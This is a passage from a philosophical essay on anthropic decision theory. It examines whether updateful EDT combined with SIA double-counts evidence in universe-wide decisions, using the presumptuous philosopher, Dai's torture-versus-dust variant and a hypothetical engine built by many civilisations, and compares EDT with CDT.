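Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", which he devised as an objection to SIA, also ties a decision to a fact about the whole universe. In Armstrong's version, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither possibility. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is true when a philosopher announces that SIA already makes the larger universe almost certain, and offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

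Armstrong notes that the argument needs more than one philosopher. If each possible universe contained exactly one, SIA would leave the odds even, because the larger universe's extra observers would make any given observer there proportionally less likely to be the philosopher. So he assumes one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. Under his theory, which uses only the prior, a selfish philosopher bets at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total winnings bets at a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers win if the universe is large. Armstrong finds this no stranger than other calculations that combine very large utilities with very small probabilities.

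In *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, Wei Dai has the philosopher decide whether to run the experiment, which now costs 1 dollar. If people skip it and wrongly assume that the larger universe is real, they eventually build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. The larger universe has a trillion times as many people making this choice. An updateless agent leaves the probability at 50% and finds that skipping the experiment saves a trillion people 1 dollar each for every person it kills. Dai compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether torturing one person could be better than letting an enormous number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Since the agent reaches its answer without updating, someone who dislikes that answer can't attribute it to updating, but can object to adding up tiny benefits.

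An agent that combines updateful EDT with SIA counts the extra people twice. In Armstrong's version, it would bet at $10^{48}$ to 1, where the prior supports $10^{24}$ to 1. In Dai's version, it would skip the experiment unless it valued a life at more than a trillion trillion dollars, while the updateless agent's threshold is a trillion dollars. Both agents would skip it at any ordinary value for a life.

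The philosopher's bet is therefore a poor test of double-updating, even though it looks far more reckless than the engine. The bet remains extreme even without the update. In the engine case, by contrast, there are $N$ civilisations whatever the parameter's value, the numbers are modest, and dropping the update reverses the decision.

### In what sense is building a mistake?

Building has an expected loss of about 2 units per civilisation under the prior, and an expected gain of 0.65 under the civilisation's updated beliefs. A critic can't point to actual losses here, as they could with many bets on different statements, because there is only one parameter with one value. The universe either gains 0.95$N$ units or loses 5$N$.

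If there were many such parameters, the losses would become practically certain, but each civilisation would then decline because it would be linked to many other decisions that look bad to it. So distant correlations fail in the same cases where nobody can point to an actual loss. One commenter under *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* objects to Dai's calculation because they care only about whichever world is real. Someone who shares this attitude, is 95% confident that the parameter is high, and counts everyone who would build has no reason to decline.

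The critic can still say what the civilisation gets wrong. Imagine an outside adviser who picks one civilisation at random, asks for its reading and then decides for everyone. If the reading is "high", the adviser tells every civilisation with a "high" reading to build, and otherwise tells nobody to build. Even judged ex ante, this plan is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.95N - 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 5N \approx +0.33N$$

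The adviser should count the likelihood ratio twice because the plan has two safeguards. If the parameter is low, the random reading will probably stop the whole project, and if it doesn't, only 5% of civilisations will build.

The civilisation does the adviser's calculation without the adviser's first safeguard, because its own reading doesn't determine whether the others build. If the parameter is low, it will probably get the reading "low", but 5% of civilisations will still get "high", reason in the same way and build. The critic objects to using the 95% credence to weight a total that already depends on how many civilisations got each reading. A defender of updating can reply that the reading is a random sample from the civilisation's own point of view, so 95% is the right credence. That may be right, but it doesn't justify using the credence to weight that total.

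### Would such a decision ever arise?

The participant who proposed the argument from distant correlations thinks it would fail only in quite extreme situations. They expect to believe, until the universe runs out of usable energy, that there is a larger and more complicated range of possible worlds they haven't explored, and that they are tiny in comparison. They would therefore always have reason to bet at 50-50 on a question they know nothing about, because that would be the best general policy.

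History gives this expectation some support. A commenter under Dai's essay observes that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so anyone who always predicted this would have been right. Another replies that the steady-state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory and was rejected. But the engine depends on variety. If additional space only contains more civilisations measuring the same parameter, $w$ doesn't change. The participant's expectation protects them only if the unexplored part contains many important decisions about other facts. They may be entitled to assume this, since they include worlds with different logical truths, but anyone who doubts that such worlds make sense can't include them in the sum.

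The participant admits that an exception is possible. They would need to have no remaining uncertainty about what lies beyond the worlds they know, and to believe that their decision was very important and linked to few decisions of other kinds. They would also have to find worlds in which the proven theorem is false so inconceivable that they could never cooperate with anyone there. At that point, they say, normal probabilities and betting rules no longer work for them.

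For the two-theorem case, the participant suggests a replacement in which four subagents, one for each combination of true and false theorems, share a person's wealth equally. Normally the subagents care about one another, so they make any bet that increases their total. But if some of the worlds are inconceivable to the others, they stop caring about one another, and a bet on X would only transfer money from three of them to the fourth. Those three refuse, and only the subagent that believes both theorems bets its quarter of the wealth on X. This avoids double-updating, but only because the size of the bet no longer depends on the odds. The participant concedes that the replacement "sounds a bit like an epicycle" and later says that their final view doesn't need it.

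They later reply that double-updating arguments assume utility is proportional to money, which is reasonable for small donations to charity but doubtful for decisions that affect the whole universe. They might refuse to bet on either side of such a question.

Nonlinear utility would change which bets an agent gets wrong, but it wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose everyone with a "high" reading builds. Let $G$ be how much better this makes the universe if the parameter is high, and $B$ how much worse if it is low. Both are measured in utility, so they can include any aversion to huge losses. By the prior, building is right if $G$ is greater than $B$, but an updateful EDT civilisation builds if $19G$ is greater than $B$. Whatever the shape of the utility function, there can be engines for which $B$ lies between $G$ and $19G$, and the civilisation will build them even though doing so is a mistake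 ex ante.

### Committing first, or accepting the verdict

A civilisation that can bind itself before it measures the parameter will rule out the engine, because it gets the same −2.03 that the prior gives, so DiGiovanni's general defence of updateful agents applies here too. But universal facts are easy to learn early. People knew the atomic number of iron long before anyone worried about evidential correlation, and a civilisation may measure a parameter decades before it learns that an engine depends on it. If half the civilisations commit in time and the other half build whenever their reading is "high", the average loss is still about 1 unit. A civilisation could do better by adopting a general rule for all parameters it has not yet measured, such as refusing any engine whose possible loss exceeds the likelihood ratio of the measurement, but this would not help with parameters it already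 knows.

If no commitment was possible, DiGiovanni would also accept the verdict, for the reasons he gives in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* for accepting Briggs's bets. Carlsmith (2022) similarly suggests in *A Stranger Priority?* that we should consider accepting the presumptuous philosopher's confidence. However, one can share that confidence, or accept the philosopher's bet as Armstrong does, without accepting the engine, because neither requires counting the same people twice.

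Distant correlations do make the verdict easier to accept. Finnveden originally objected to errors in mundane situations. If distant correlations correct those, the remaining errors are in decisions that concern the whole universe and have almost no counterparts. Nobody has experience of such decisions, so a strong intuition that building the engine is absurd is weaker evidence than the same intuition about a calculator. The arithmetic about the adviser's missing safeguard doesn't depend on that intuition.

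### Would a causal agent do better?

Finnveden has a further reason for being unhappy with EDT. He thinks updateful EDT is "actively worse than CDT in some cases", because it probably allows Dutch books that wouldn't work against a CDT agent. This problem is in addition to the gains an agent might miss by not being updateless enough, such as the million dollars in transparent Newcomb.

The engine is such a case. A CDT civilisation that updates by SIA counts only its own engine, so it values building at −4.05 and declines, which is also the best policy ex ante. The EDT civilisation builds. Suppose it has also accepted a side bet before the measurement that wins 3 units if the parameter is low and loses 2.90 if it is high. The civilisations then lose an average of about 2 units each, whichever value the parameter has. A CDT civilisation avoids this loss because it ignores other civilisations'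 engines, as the CDT agent in Conitzer's coloured rooms ignored the bet in the other room.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proves that a thirder who follows CDT gets the highest possible ex ante payoff in every additive game, meaning one whose total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each decision.

The result requires payoffs that add up, and a universal disaster might not. Suppose the civilisations live close together, and a single failed engine would cost every one of them 100 units. If there are many civilisations and the parameter is low, some of them will almost certainly get the reading "high". A CDT civilisation that expects the others to build reasons that, if the parameter is low, they will destroy everything anyway. Its own engine can then do no further harm, and it gains 1 unit if the parameter is high, so it builds. If every civilisation reasons like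 this, their expectations of one another are correct, and the policy loses an average of 49.5 units per civilisation. (A CDT civilisation that expects nobody else to build will also refrain, so the outcome depends on what they happen to expect.)

A civilisation using updateful EDT refuses to build in this case, because it treats its choice as evidence about the others' choices and expects about −4.1 units per civilisation (0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 100) if they all build. It still double-updates, and would build if each civilisation would lose less than about 18 units in the disaster, although the correct limit is 0.95 units. But it avoids the worst outcome that CDT permits. So Finnveden is right that updateful EDT does worse than CDT in some cases, but CDT does much worse in others, including the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

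Being nearly certain of CDT may not protect an impartial civilisation either. Suppose it hedges between theories according to the stakes under each, as the Evidentialist's Wager recommends. With 1% credence in EDT, it then weighs 0.01 × 0.65$N$ against 0.99 × 4.05, so it builds if there are more than about 615 civilisations. Distant dilemmas could prevent this for the calculator bet, but they don't in a universal decision with a small $w$.

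### Right acts for contingent reasons

The participant would say that the calculation behind the bad calculator bet was incomplete and that EDT always required the complete sum, so distant correlations don't merely cover up a mistake. This describes EDT fairly, but it doesn't answer Finnveden's question about what happens when there are hardly any distant correlations to include.

Suppose $w$ is 0.5, so a civilisation with the reading "high" declines to build its engine. Its astronomers then discover that life elsewhere is much less varied than they had thought, and $w$ falls to 0.2. The civilisation now builds the engine, although it has learned nothing new about the parameter or the engine. An updateless civilisation would have declined both before and after the discovery.

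It is normal for an impartial EDT agent to care about the dilemmas others face. In the charitable version of Newcomb's problem, a thousand copies elsewhere made taking one box about a thousand times more valuable, but they only strengthened a reason the agent already had. In the engine case, the agent's reason to decline comes entirely from dilemmas unrelated to engines, even though building is a bad policy whether or not those dilemmas exist.

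People who want advice about ordinary bets can accept updateful EDT with distant correlations, since they will probably never meet an exception. There is more reason to object if a decision theory should also explain why an act is right, because this one recommends refusing the calculator bet without classifying the double count as an error.

Nobody can measure $w$, so a civilisation facing a universal decision might not know whether it was in one of the exceptional cases. One civilisation might estimate $w$ at 0.5 and decline to build, while another with identical readings might estimate it at 0.2 and build.
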